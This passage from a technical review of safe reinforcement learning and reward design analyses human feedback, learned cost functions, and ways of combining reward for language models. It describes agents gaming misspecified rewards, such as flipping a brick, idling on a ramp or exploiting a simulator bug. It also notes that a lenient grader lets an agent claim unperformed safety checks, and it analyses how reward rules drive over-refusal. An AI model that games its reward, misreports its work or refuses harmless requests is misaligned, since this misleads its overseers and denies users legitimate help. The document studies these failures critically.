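Belouadah and colleagues also compared other ways of enforcing a limit in the CSPO tests described in the previous section. Five of the nine tasks penalise robots for moving too fast, and four penalise them for entering unsafe areas. The table shows the return, with the average cost per episode in brackets, for CSPO, the basic Lagrangian method, a PID version of it, and C-TRPO, a 2025 method that restricts each update to a region designed to contain only safe policies. The cost limit is 25.

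| Task | CSPO | Basic Lagrangian | PID | C-TRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,043 (18.0) |
| Humanoid | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,417 (26.4) | 5,451 (15.9) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,749 (15.3) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,597 (23.2) |
| Swimmer | 91 (4.8) | 64 (30.5) | 67 (24.7) | 68 (16.5) |
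| CarButton | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | −1.36 (32.7) | 0.65 (34.8) |
| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 23.1 (28.3) |
| PointButton | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 6.5 (28.9) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 19.3 (24.8) |

The basic method stayed within the limit on five of the nine tasks, and three of its four misses were smaller than the margin of error. PID control also stayed within the limit on five. It helped greatly on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but its returns on the navigation tasks were much lower than the basic method's. C-TRPO met the limit on all five movement tasks but only one of the four navigation tasks.

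CSPO's advantage over the basic method is clearest on Hopper. On Ant and Humanoid, their returns differ by 3% or less. On HalfCheetah, CSPO left much of its allowance unused, but caution alone doesn't explain its weaker result, because C-TRPO used no more and still earned over a third more reward. Some of these figures vary widely between training runs.

Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long training took to bring the average cost back under the limit after a violation. On Humanoid, CSPO took an average of 2.3 rounds of training where small policy changes had little effect on cost, and 6.2 where they had a large effect. These violations may be harmless in a simulator, but a robot learning among people would exceed its limit throughout those rounds. The researchers add that CSPO needs accurate estimates of how policy changes affect cost, and that these estimates may become noisy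 when violations are rare.

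## Rewards and punishments given by people and automated graders

Designers may recognise good behaviour even when they can't write a formula for it. They can have a person reward and punish the agent during training, or have a grading model score what it does. Most learning algorithms add up the resulting numbers as if they came from a formula, but people do not give rewards the way a formula does.

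### Trainers praise more than they punish

In TAMER, a training method by Knox and Stone, a person watches the agent and presses one key to reward it (+1) and another to punish it (−1). A program learns to predict these rewards, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone reexamined the records of 46 people who had trained agents by giving them rewards and punishments. Of these, 27 had taught Tetris and 19 had taught mountain car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts.

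Eight of the Tetris trainers did so even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) reports this as 17% of the participants in the Tetris task, but the original paper gives no percentage. Eight is 17% of all 46 trainers but 30% of the 27 who taught Tetris, so the 17% was probably calculated from the wrong total.

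Eggers and colleagues also ran a small study in which fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy and pressed keys to praise or criticise the robot. Half of the recordings showed clear failures. Participants gave on average 1.7 positive responses per negative one when the robot had a plain face, and 2.65 when it had a cute face with large eyes. The difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.061), although Eggers and colleagues treat it as established in their conclusion. A ratio above 1 does not prove a bias towards praise either, since a failed attempt can contain plenty of good movements.

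### Loops worth repeating forever

Surplus praise does the most damage when the agent adds up future rewards. Suppose a robot is one step from its goal, and the trainer will reward that step with 1. Nearby is a loop on which the trainer's rewards average 0.5 per step. Finishing ends the episode and is worth 1, while going round the loop forever is worth

$$0.5 + 0.5\gamma + 0.5\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}$$

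The loop's value is 50 for γ = 0.99, 5 for γ = 0.9 and 0.5 for γ = 0, so the robot finishes only if γ is below 0.5. Without discounting, the loop's value is infinite, and no finite reward for reaching the goal can exceed it. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. Careless shaping bonuses create the same kind of loop, but here no designer chose the bonus.

Knox and Stone tested the idea using the reward functions learned from the 19 mountain-car trainers. They fixed each function and trained new agents on it with different discount factors. With γ = 1, all 19 functions produced a car that never reached the top within 400 steps, the worst possible result. With γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. In all 19 cases, the agent collected more predicted human reward with γ = 1 than with γ = 0, even though it did worse at the task. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained with γ = 1,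 and each was repeating a circuit.

The trainers in that test had taught agents that ignored future reward, and they might have used the keys differently with an agent that considered it. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which 42 people taught a simulated robot to cross a small grid while it used the discount factor being tested. Success again fell as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 was not.

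These trainers adapted to the discount factor they were assigned. Everyone assigned γ = 0 gave more reward than punishment, while most of those assigned 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment. One trainer with γ = 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key had any effect. Even so, the rewards learned from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one loop with a positive total.

### Short horizons and hidden endings

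The first remedy is a short horizon. With γ = 0, as in TAMER, the agent compares only the next rewards, so a loop can't build up value. Earlier projects had mostly used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, and Knox and Stone were the first to point out the pattern and give a reason for it. (One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13%.)

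The drawback is that the trainer has to direct every move. When something blocks the usual route, an agent that has only learned which step earns praise in each position can't look for another route the way an agent that has learned the goal can.

Praise for the wrong actions can also mislead an agent with a short horizon. Eggers and colleagues tested TAMER in a small grid with holes and a monster, and made two thirds of the feedback positive. Its return never rose above −18 in ten episodes. Undeserved praise probably made bad moves look as good as the right ones. The value of a loop can't explain the low return, because TAMER ignores future reward.

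The modified version did better by randomly turning some praise into criticism when the trainer seemed too generous. It estimates the trainer's generosity by comparing the feedback with the task's own reward, but a designer who has that reward could train the agent on it directly. The method therefore helps least when no such reward is available, which is when human feedback is most needed.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) propose hiding the end of the episode from the agent. When the robot reaches the goal, the program moves it back to the start, and the agent treats this as an ordinary step. Reaching the goal then no longer stops the praise. If the trainer gives 1 for each step on the right route, repeating that route forever is worth 100 with γ = 0.99, twice as much as the loop. In their experiment, agents that could plan almost perfectly generally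 did well at every discount factor below 1.

Praise caused problems again when the algorithm mainly updated its estimates for states near the robot, as many standard algorithms do. Designers also need to be careful with episodes that end in failure, because if a collision returns the robot to the start, the robot loses only the time it needs to get back, plus whatever punishment the trainer gives.

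### Feedback as communication

Trainers may create these loops because they do not think of their rewards as amounts to be added up. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* compares two accounts of what teachers expect. In the first, the learner tries to maximise its total reward, and in the second, it treats each reward or punishment as a comment on the action it has just taken. People trained virtual animals in two experiments, first by judging isolated actions and then over a period of learning. Both experiments supported the second account. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, compares the same two accounts and also favours the second.

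Suppose a trainer gives the warehouse robot a punishment of −1 for leaving its marked lane, then a reward of +1 for each of the three steps it takes to return. Each of the four responses is correct as a comment on what the robot just did, but together they give it a net reward of 2 every time it leaves the lane and returns.

People seem to read punishment as communication too. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates disapproval to work as well as a harmful one. An algorithm that maximises the sum of its rewards would ignore a harmless punishment if it counted as zero.

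The two readings can differ greatly for safety requirements. A trainer who presses the punishment key when the robot touches somebody probably means that it must never do that. The algorithm records −1, which a single press of the reward key cancels. Knox and Stone told their trainers that pressing faster would make the feedback stronger, but it would take fifty presses to match the earlier warehouse penalty of 50.

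### What silence means

A trainer who presses neither the reward key nor the punishment key may be satisfied, undecided or looking away, so the program needs a rule for handling steps without feedback. These steps can be common. Knox and Stone excluded grid-world trainers who responded fewer than twice per 100 steps, so a trainer who gave no feedback on 98 of every 100 steps could still be included.

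In the grid world, silence from the trainer counted as a reward of 0. The meaning of that 0 depends on the trainer's habits. If a trainer rewards every correct step and stays silent after the rest, 0 is the lowest score available and works as criticism. If the trainer mostly punishes, 0 is the highest score and works as approval.

Counting a trainer's silence as 0 can erase what the agent has learned. Suppose the agent predicts the trainer's response to each step and moves that prediction a fifth of the way towards each new response. If the trainer stops praising a step once the agent does it reliably, a prediction of 1 falls to 0.11 after ten silent repetitions.

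In the mountain car task, the program learned only from steps that received a response. This preserves earlier lessons, but a trainer can no longer show mild disapproval by withholding praise. The program also has no evidence about steps without a response. When a trainer is teaching a prohibition, those are most of the steps, because there is usually nothing to comment on while the robot behaves safely.

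### Which step gets the blame

Asking evaluators to judge a whole run avoids the problem of silence. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, by Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, uses such judgments to learn a cost function when the task reward and the cost limit are already known. An evaluator labels a run unsafe if anything unsafe happened during it. In harder tasks, the evaluator labels shorter segments.

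The program then has to work out which step was to blame. An obvious approach is to estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply these to get the probability that the whole run is safe. But over 500 steps, even a probability of 0.99 per step gives a product of 0.007, and training becomes unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment and train a classifier on the individual steps. With enough data, its estimate for a step is

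$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where the two counts are how often the step appears in segments with each label. If the estimate is below one half, the step has a cost of 1.

Suppose every run of the warehouse robot starts at the charger, and six of the first ten runs are unsafe because they include a contact. The other four are safe, so the charger's estimate is 0.4 and the program treats it as a cause of the contacts. If only two of the next ten runs include a contact, the totals become eight unsafe runs and twelve safe ones. The estimate rises to 0.6, and the program no longer treats the charger as a cause.

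If the labels are correct, the errors all fall on the safe side. A truly unsafe step never appears in a segment labelled safe, so the program always catches it, whereas it may wrongly blame a harmless step. The learned cost is therefore never lower than the true cost, and a policy that respects the limit on the first also respects it on the second. (This assumes that the feedback covers every state.)

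The learned cost makes agents too cautious. In a task where a simulated car circles between two boundaries, agents with the learned cost had an average return of 9.4, while the best run with the true cost had a return of 14.3. An agent that avoids a state wrongly judged unsafe also collects no new evidence that could correct the error. Loosening the cost limit raised the return in this task, but designers lose the guarantee if they loosen it by more than the overestimate.

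The number of labels depends mostly on the length of the segments. When the evaluator judged single steps, the number of labels is the number of runs times the number of steps per run. Chirra and colleagues save effort by showing the evaluator only those runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. The table gives the range of averages across tasks.

| Tasks | Runs shown | Steps per run | What each label covers | Labels |
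| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven tasks with limits on position or speed | 647 to 4,170 | 500 or 1,000 | whole run | 647 to 4,170 |
| Three driving tasks | 2,912 to 6,242 | 100 | one step | 0.29 to 0.62 million |
| Four tasks with obstacles | 3,368 to 7,892 | 1,000 | one step | 3.4 to 7.9 million |

A person could judge a few thousand runs, but 7.9 million labels would take 91 days without a break at one label per second. Whole-run labels did not work well for the obstacle tasks because contacts were so brief that an unsafe label also covered too many harmless steps. In the driving tasks, untrained cars were so unsafe that an evaluator would have labelled every long segment unsafe.

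In these experiments, a script rather than a person produced the labels from the true cost. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback would be noisier. The guarantee is particularly sensitive to evaluators who overlook contacts. If no run has more than one contact and a lenient evaluator overlooks half of them, the estimate for a contact rises to one half, and the program treats touching people as safe.

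### When the agent can refuse

Developers of language models often score a whole answer with one number, which may come from a grading model trained on people's judgements. Unlike a delivery robot, a language model can decline almost any request and still produce a well-formed answer.

If the reward only penalizes harmful answers, refusing everything earns the highest possible score. If it measures only helpfulness, clear and complete instructions for making a poison score well. Developers therefore have to combine the two, and a poor combination can cause over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

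Let h be an answer's helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A weighted sum subtracts a penalty for whatever safety is missing:

$$R = h - w\,(1-s)$$

A second approach is to train separate models for reward and cost, as Dai, Pan and colleagues did in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Training then maximises average helpfulness subject to a limit d on average harm:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[h] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[1-s] \le d$$

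The Lagrangian method turns this into a weighted sum whose weight changes during training. OpenAI's safe-completions method, introduced in 2025, multiplies the two scores instead:

$$R = h \times s$$

Finally, a gate gives the answer its helpfulness score if it passes every safety item, and 0 if it fails one. The table applies these rules to five invented answers, with w = 2. It treats the dangerous detail in the second answer as a failed safety item. (Separate models would give the same scores as the weighted sum whenever the multiplier happened to be 2.)

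| Answer | h | s | Weighted sum | Product | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete and safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearly right, with one dangerous detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Refusal that offers a safe alternative | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete but harmful | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The nearly right answer scores higher than the safe alternative under the weighted sum and the product, but lower under the gate. The weighted sum's ranking depends on w, and at w = 5 the nearly right answer scores −0.1, less than a bare refusal.

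### How each rule treats uncertainty

Language models often can't tell whether an answer will do harm. Suppose a complete answer has probability q of being harmful. Its expected score under the weighted sum is 1 − wq, so a bare refusal, which scores 0, does better when q is above 1/w. With w = 50, the model learns to refuse any request with more than a 2% chance of harm. If 3% of the people who ask about the toxic dose of a painkiller intend harm, the model also refuses the other 97%.

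A limit on average harm can correct this, because the multiplier falls when refusals push harm well below the limit. But if 1% of requests are dangerous and the limit is 1%, a model can fully comply with every dangerous request and still meet the limit.

The product and the gate never give a score below zero, so a bare refusal can't score higher than an attempt to help. This removes one cause of over-refusal but also weakens the incentive for caution. In the example, attempting a complete answer has an expected score of 1 − q under either rule, where q is the risk of harm. If a safe alternative scores 0.3, the attempt has the higher expected score unless the risk exceeds 70%. For the model to favor the safe alternative whenever the risk exceeds 1%, the grader would have to give that alternative 0.99. How carefully a model trained this way behaves may therefore depend heavily on how its grader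 scores a good refusal.

The product rewards partial improvements. Removing half the danger from the nearly right answer raises its score from 0.72 to 0.81. Under the gate, the score stays at 0 until the answer passes every safety item.

### A gate in emergency medicine

*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) tests language models in a simulated emergency department, where they look up patient records and place orders. Its 195 tasks have 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, of which 515 are safety-critical, such as not ordering a blood thinner for a patient who may have a torn aorta. The reward is the share of criteria met, or 0 if any safety-critical criterion fails. Dent reports that models routinely met 10 of 11 criteria and scored 0 because the one they missed was safety-critical. Missing an ordinary criterion instead would have given 0.91.

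| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts that met every criterion | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Attempts that failed a safety-critical criterion | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| Average reward | 0.634 | 0.546 |

Since the failed attempts contribute nothing to the average, the attempts that passed the gate must have met about 87% and 83% of their criteria.

The gate becomes harder to pass as the number of safety items grows. A model that satisfies each item with probability 0.95, independently of the others, satisfies all of them 86% of the time when there are three items and 60% when there are ten. On tasks with many steps, Claude met every criterion in 1.0% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in none, although they often met around half of the criteria.

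Dent chose the gate because in emergency medicine, otherwise competent work cannot make up for a lethal error. The gate enforces this when scoring a finished attempt, but not when training a model to maximise its average score. An approach that has a 5% chance of a lethal error but otherwise meets every criterion averages 0.95, while one that is always safe and meets 90% of the criteria averages 0.9, so training would favour the first. An attempt that has already failed one safety item also loses nothing by failing another.

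Training could also stall. Some algorithms learn from differences in score between attempts at the same task, and if every attempt scores 0, there are no differences to learn from.

Dent released HealthCraft for evaluation, has not trained a model on it and warns that its reward is not ready for training, partly because the criteria that require restraint are too easy to meet. Most tasks call for action, so Dent added ten in which the model should hold back. In a pilot, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 met 92.9% of the criteria on these ten tasks, while Dent had expected about 65%. Training on criteria this easy to meet could teach a model to avoid specific forbidden actions without improving its judgement. A model that did nothing would also satisfy any criterion that only forbids an action, so a reward made up mostly of such criteria would encourage over-refusal.

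The models still made dangerous errors on the restraint tasks. In four of six attempts, they gave insulin to a patient whose condition came from alcohol rather than diabetes. In two of six, they gave a clot-dissolving drug to a patient whose speech problem came from low blood sugar.

### Automated graders can be too generous

HealthCraft checks some criteria against a log of the agent's actions and uses a second language model to judge the others. To test this judge, Dent rewrote 44 of its criteria as fixed rules and applied them to the same attempts. The rules and the judge agreed on 76.1% of 264 verdicts. In 46 of the 63 disagreements, the judge had passed an action that the log did not show as successfully completed. On safety-critical criteria, the judge made this error in five of the six disagreements.

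An agent trained on such verdicts could earn reward by describing a safety check convincingly without carrying it out. A gate does not prevent this if the judge passes the missing check. The opposite error is also serious under a gate, because one mistaken failure reduces a perfect attempt's score to 0. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of safety items, a flawless attempt with five such items scores 0 about 14% of the time.

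Faults in the surrounding software can also distort the reward. After Dent fixed six bugs, GPT-5.4's average reward rose from 0.264 to 0.546, while Claude's fell from 0.730 to 0.634. Dent recommends using fixed rules where the log is enough to determine whether a criterion was met. Dent considers these rules reliable enough to replace the judge in the reward for ten of the 44 rewritten criteria.

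## How rewards go wrong in engineering applications

A reward is misspecified when it ranks one behaviour above another that its designers prefer. Designers can cause this by leaving something out, measuring the wrong thing or getting a sign wrong, and each mistake needs a different repair. Nearly all the documented cases come from simulation, and in some, researchers introduced the error on purpose to study it.

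### A missing quantity

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote faulty rewards for four simulated tasks. They trained agents on these rewards and scored the agents with a second reward that represented the true objective. In one task, the agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, it sees the last four hours of glucose levels and doses and chooses the next dose. The faulty reward is based on a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low blood sugar and leaves out monetary cost.

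Agents with larger neural networks reduced this risk further but gave more insulin. An emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. Even so, the larger agents' treatment was more expensive overall. Including both costs in the reward corrects this problem.

Whether this is an error depends on the patient. Pan and colleagues judge it as somebody who wants the cheapest treatment would, but a patient with good insurance may well prefer the lower risk.

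Two robots described earlier are more recent examples. The York delivery vehicle (2025) had no term for energy in its reward, and the simulated care robot (2026) scored well on its task reward while pressing dangerously hard on a patient's arm.

### A proxy in place of the goal

In another of the four tasks, cars on a ramp join a highway, and the agent controls some of them. The true objective is to keep the average commute short without much acceleration. The faulty reward replaces commuting time with the cars' average speed, which seems equivalent.

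Suppose 20 cars are driving at 20 m/s, and letting one more car in slows everyone to 18 m/s. The average speed is 18 m/s if the car merges and 20 × 20/21 ≈ 19 m/s if it stops on the ramp, so a reward for average speed favours stopping. But over one kilometre, each trip takes 56 seconds if the car merges, while the average trip takes at least 76 seconds if it waits on the ramp for ten minutes.

Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while large ones learned to keep the car stopped on the ramp. Rewarding short commutes directly would correct this, as long as the measurement includes cars that have not arrived.

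### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards. For each one, they varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and checked whether larger networks did worse on the true objective.

| Task | Fault in the reward | Larger networks did worse | The change was abrupt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
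| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | no | no |
| Epidemic | Omits political cost | yes | yes |
| Riverraid (a video game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | no | no |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

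In the epidemic task, the agent raises or lowers restrictions on a simulated population. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because strict rules without visible illness may cause unrest. As with insulin, this judgment depends on their choice of true objective.

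Besides network size, training time and the precision of the agent's control can affect the true score. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm, but longer training on the reward that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true score and then lowered it. In the traffic task, giving the agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true score while the faulty reward stayed about the same.

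These failures are hard to predict from an early version of the agent. In most of the cases tested, the faulty and true rewards were correlated across runs, more strongly early in training than at the end. A designer who compared the two rewards on an early agent's behaviour would probably have approved the faulty one.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller network that people had checked. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, one detector scored 89% on a traffic task but 45% on the epidemic task. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task.

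### A measurement the agent can influence

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The published reward gives 0.25 per step when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, on the reasoning that only a brick in the gripper can be that high. An earlier version calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent learned to flip the brick over. If that point was on the underside, for instance, flipping the brick would have raised the point without any grasp.

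Choosing a better reference point closes this loophole. Popov and colleagues also eliminated the need for the grasping reward by starting episodes at random points along a successful run, so the arm sometimes began with the brick already in its grip. Every agent then learned the task within a million steps with only a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise. With the same reward, the agents learned nothing when both bricks always started on the table.

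In another failed version, the agent held on to the brick because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Stacking is still the best policy under the published reward values. For example, if 50 steps remain and placing the brick takes five unrewarded steps, stacking earns 45 and holding on earns 12.5. But an agent that has never stacked the bricks has only experienced losing the grasping reward, so a reward can fail in training even when the right behaviour would earn the most.

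A simulator can also produce false measurements. When Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in Riverraid for keeping a plane alive with as little shooting as possible, some agents collected the survival reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while time ran on. This problem needs to be fixed in the simulator rather than in the reward.

### One outcome counted twice

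In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to write a reward for a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as few of them hungry as possible, so it has to eat repeatedly. It can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1.

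Drinking is useful here only because it allows the agent to eat. A designer who rewards eating and also rewards not being thirsty therefore counts the benefit of drinking twice. One participant did this with the following rewards per step:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns about 0.3 × 200 = 60, but the agent never eats. Going to the food earns less on average. If the food is nine steps away, the agent becomes thirsty before arriving on 61% of trips, and each step back to the water then subtracts 1 from its total reward.

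Booth and colleagues attribute such mistakes to a common habit of judging how good each state is and using those judgements as rewards. Most participants (83%) did this, while only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. One participant who did remark on it said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", and that a penalty for being both hungry and thirsty made matters worse, since the agent would stay at the water rather than look for food. This participant still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty.

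The simplest correction is to give a reward of 1 for each step without hunger and nothing for thirst, which all the available algorithms could learn from. The reward can also encourage drinking, as long as the agent never benefits from waiting. In an earlier study of a similar task, the best reward penalized the agent 0.05 per step for being both hungry and thirsty and 0.01 for being only hungry. Drinking therefore reduces the penalty slightly, but the agent is still penalized for standing at the water while hungry.

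### A reversed sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug in an OpenAI training run. The reward combined a score learned from people's ratings of text with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's writing (a KL penalty). A code change reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Because raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even after innocent openings.

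Suppose the intended reward is r − 0.1k, where r is the score, k is the drift, and 0.1 is an invented weight. The first reversal turns this into −r + 0.1k. The model's output stayed coherent, which suggests that the second reversal corrected the sign of the drift penalty but not of the score, giving −r − 0.1k.

| Text | r | k | Intended: r − 0.1k | Both parts reversed: −r + 0.1k | Only the score reversed: −r − 0.1k |
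| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Explicit | −3 | 2 | −3.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Gibberish | −2 | 20 | −4 | 4 | 0 |

With both parts reversed, gibberish scores highest. With only the score reversed, explicit text does, as in the actual run.

Restoring the sign fixes the bug. A short test before training could catch such a bug by scoring one good text and one forbidden text, and stopping if the forbidden one gets a higher reward. This error is especially harmful when the reward includes safety terms, because the most heavily penalised behaviour becomes the most heavily rewarded. The York vehicle's published formula had the same fault, though apparently only in print.

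### A reward tuned to one algorithm or test

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. All eight groups that described their process in the driving survey had done the same.

Booth and colleagues tested how much a reward's success depends on the algorithm and its settings. They trained agents in the grid world on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by participants, all of which encoded the task correctly in easy layouts. The correlations between algorithms ranged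 from −0.08 to 0.25.

With one of these 107 rewards, an agent trained with the DDQN algorithm totalled 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, while one trained with A2C totalled 107 steps. The gap is partly luck, because the researchers chose the most extreme case. In 30 new runs with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000 steps, which is still a ninefold difference from the choice of algorithm alone.

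The participants' final rewards often worked in one layout and failed in another. Of these rewards, 83% encoded the task when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The participants knew that the reward had to work in every layout, but a participant whose training layout was easy would not have seen the problem.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could assess (15 of 22) had overfitted their reward to an algorithm. This figure is weaker than it looks, because a reward counted as overfitted if another reward the participant had tried did better by at least 20,000 steps with any one of three standard algorithms. Over 5,000 episodes, that averages four steps out of 200 per episode, and the participant may never have used the algorithm in question. Participants could also earn a $10 bonus if their own combination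 of reward and algorithm scored well, so they had little reason to care about other algorithms.

The obvious correction is to test a reward with more than one algorithm and in more than one setting, but choosing the settings is harder. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that picks the designer's next test environment. In experiments with a simulated designer, this led to better rewards than picking environments at random or by difficulty. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as one where the self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

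*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric that compares how a reward ranks patterns of behaviour with how a person ranks them. This could expose a reward that favours standing at the water. The paper warns that the metric may mislead designers if the person's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe.

### Why safety penalties do not catch these errors

A safety penalty applies only to violations that somebody listed and the program can measure. The car that stops on the ramp never hits anyone, so it incurs no collision penalty. Flipping a brick breaks no rule either. In both cases the agent could satisfy every safety requirement in the reward and still fail at the task.

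Designers can penalise each failure they see, but the agent may then fail in a different way. If they penalise cars for stopping on the ramp, a car that moves at walking pace avoids the penalty and delays its passengers almost as much. They could also require a minimum speed on the ramp, but then they have to consider what happens when the highway is full. Rewarding short commutes corrects the original mistake and makes these extra rules unnecessary.

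Neither a larger penalty nor a constraint covers an event that nobody listed. Calculating the cost separately from the reward does give some protection against coding errors. A bug that reverses the sign of the reward would leave the cost intact, so a limit on explicit text could have stopped the 2019 run from going so badly wrong. But a faulty sensor used for both the reward and the cost would corrupt both.

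Penalties can also create new errors. In the grid world, the penalty for being hungry and thirsty made the agent less willing to leave the water. The designer meant the penalty to warn the agent about a bad state, but the agent had to risk that state to complete its task.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

If designers can't list every failure in advance, an agent might learn to treat its reward as unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Their agent infers which objectives the designer could plausibly have intended and avoids risks when it plans in a new environment.

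Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes a simpler rule. The agent keeps five separate estimates of each action's value, and three annotators rate the reward. Let μ be the average estimate, σ_m the spread of the five estimates and σ_h the spread of the ratings. With Singha's settings, the agent chooses the action with the highest score

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h}$$

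An action worth 8 with a total spread of 1 scores 4, while an action worth 5 with a total spread of 0.1 scores about 4.5. The agent therefore prefers the second action, whose value is smaller but more certain.

When values are negative, the formula raises an action's score as uncertainty grows. An action worth −10 with a total spread of 1 scores −5, higher than the −6 scored by an action that is certain to be worth −6. An agent whose safety requirements are penalties would therefore discount those penalties most where it is least sure of them. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only when μ is positive.

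The main experiment uses a 10-by-10 grid with a goal that gives a reward of 10 and three traps that give a reward of 4 per visit but are bad according to the true objective. Over the last 100 training episodes, a standard algorithm (DQN) visited the traps about 4,290 times and Singha's method 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. An algorithm that enforces cost limits did no better than DQN, with 4,301 visits. A limit on trap visits would presumably have helped, but a designer would need to know about the traps to write one.

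There are several reasons to doubt this result. The annotators were simulated, and Singha made one of them much noisier at the traps (a standard deviation of 1.0, compared with 0.2 elsewhere), so the ratings marked the places to avoid. In the smallest grid, removing the annotators raised trap visits from about 0 to 4, compared with 16.2 for the basic algorithm. Disagreement among the agent's own estimates apparently prevented most visits there, but such disagreement usually shrinks as an agent gains experience, including experience of a trap.

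The published figures also conflict. A second table gives 10 and 141 trap visits for the same 10-by-10 grid, instead of 274 and 4,290. For the smallest grid, Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns, but the listed returns, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1.

The agent may not have learned the task. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the return, and an episode in the smallest grid lasts at most 40 steps, so the true return of −4.0 matches an agent that wanders for the whole episode without reaching the goal. The observed return of 9.1 fits an agent that reaches the goal in about ten steps. The two returns can't describe the same behaviour unless the true objective gives little or no credit for the goal. In the large grid, 274 trap visits add about 11 per episode, and 80 steps subtract 8. The reported average reward of 1.23 is too low for the agent to have regularly reached a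 goal worth 10. Singha describes the low reward as intentional because the agent is avoiding the traps, but an agent that does nothing would also avoid them.

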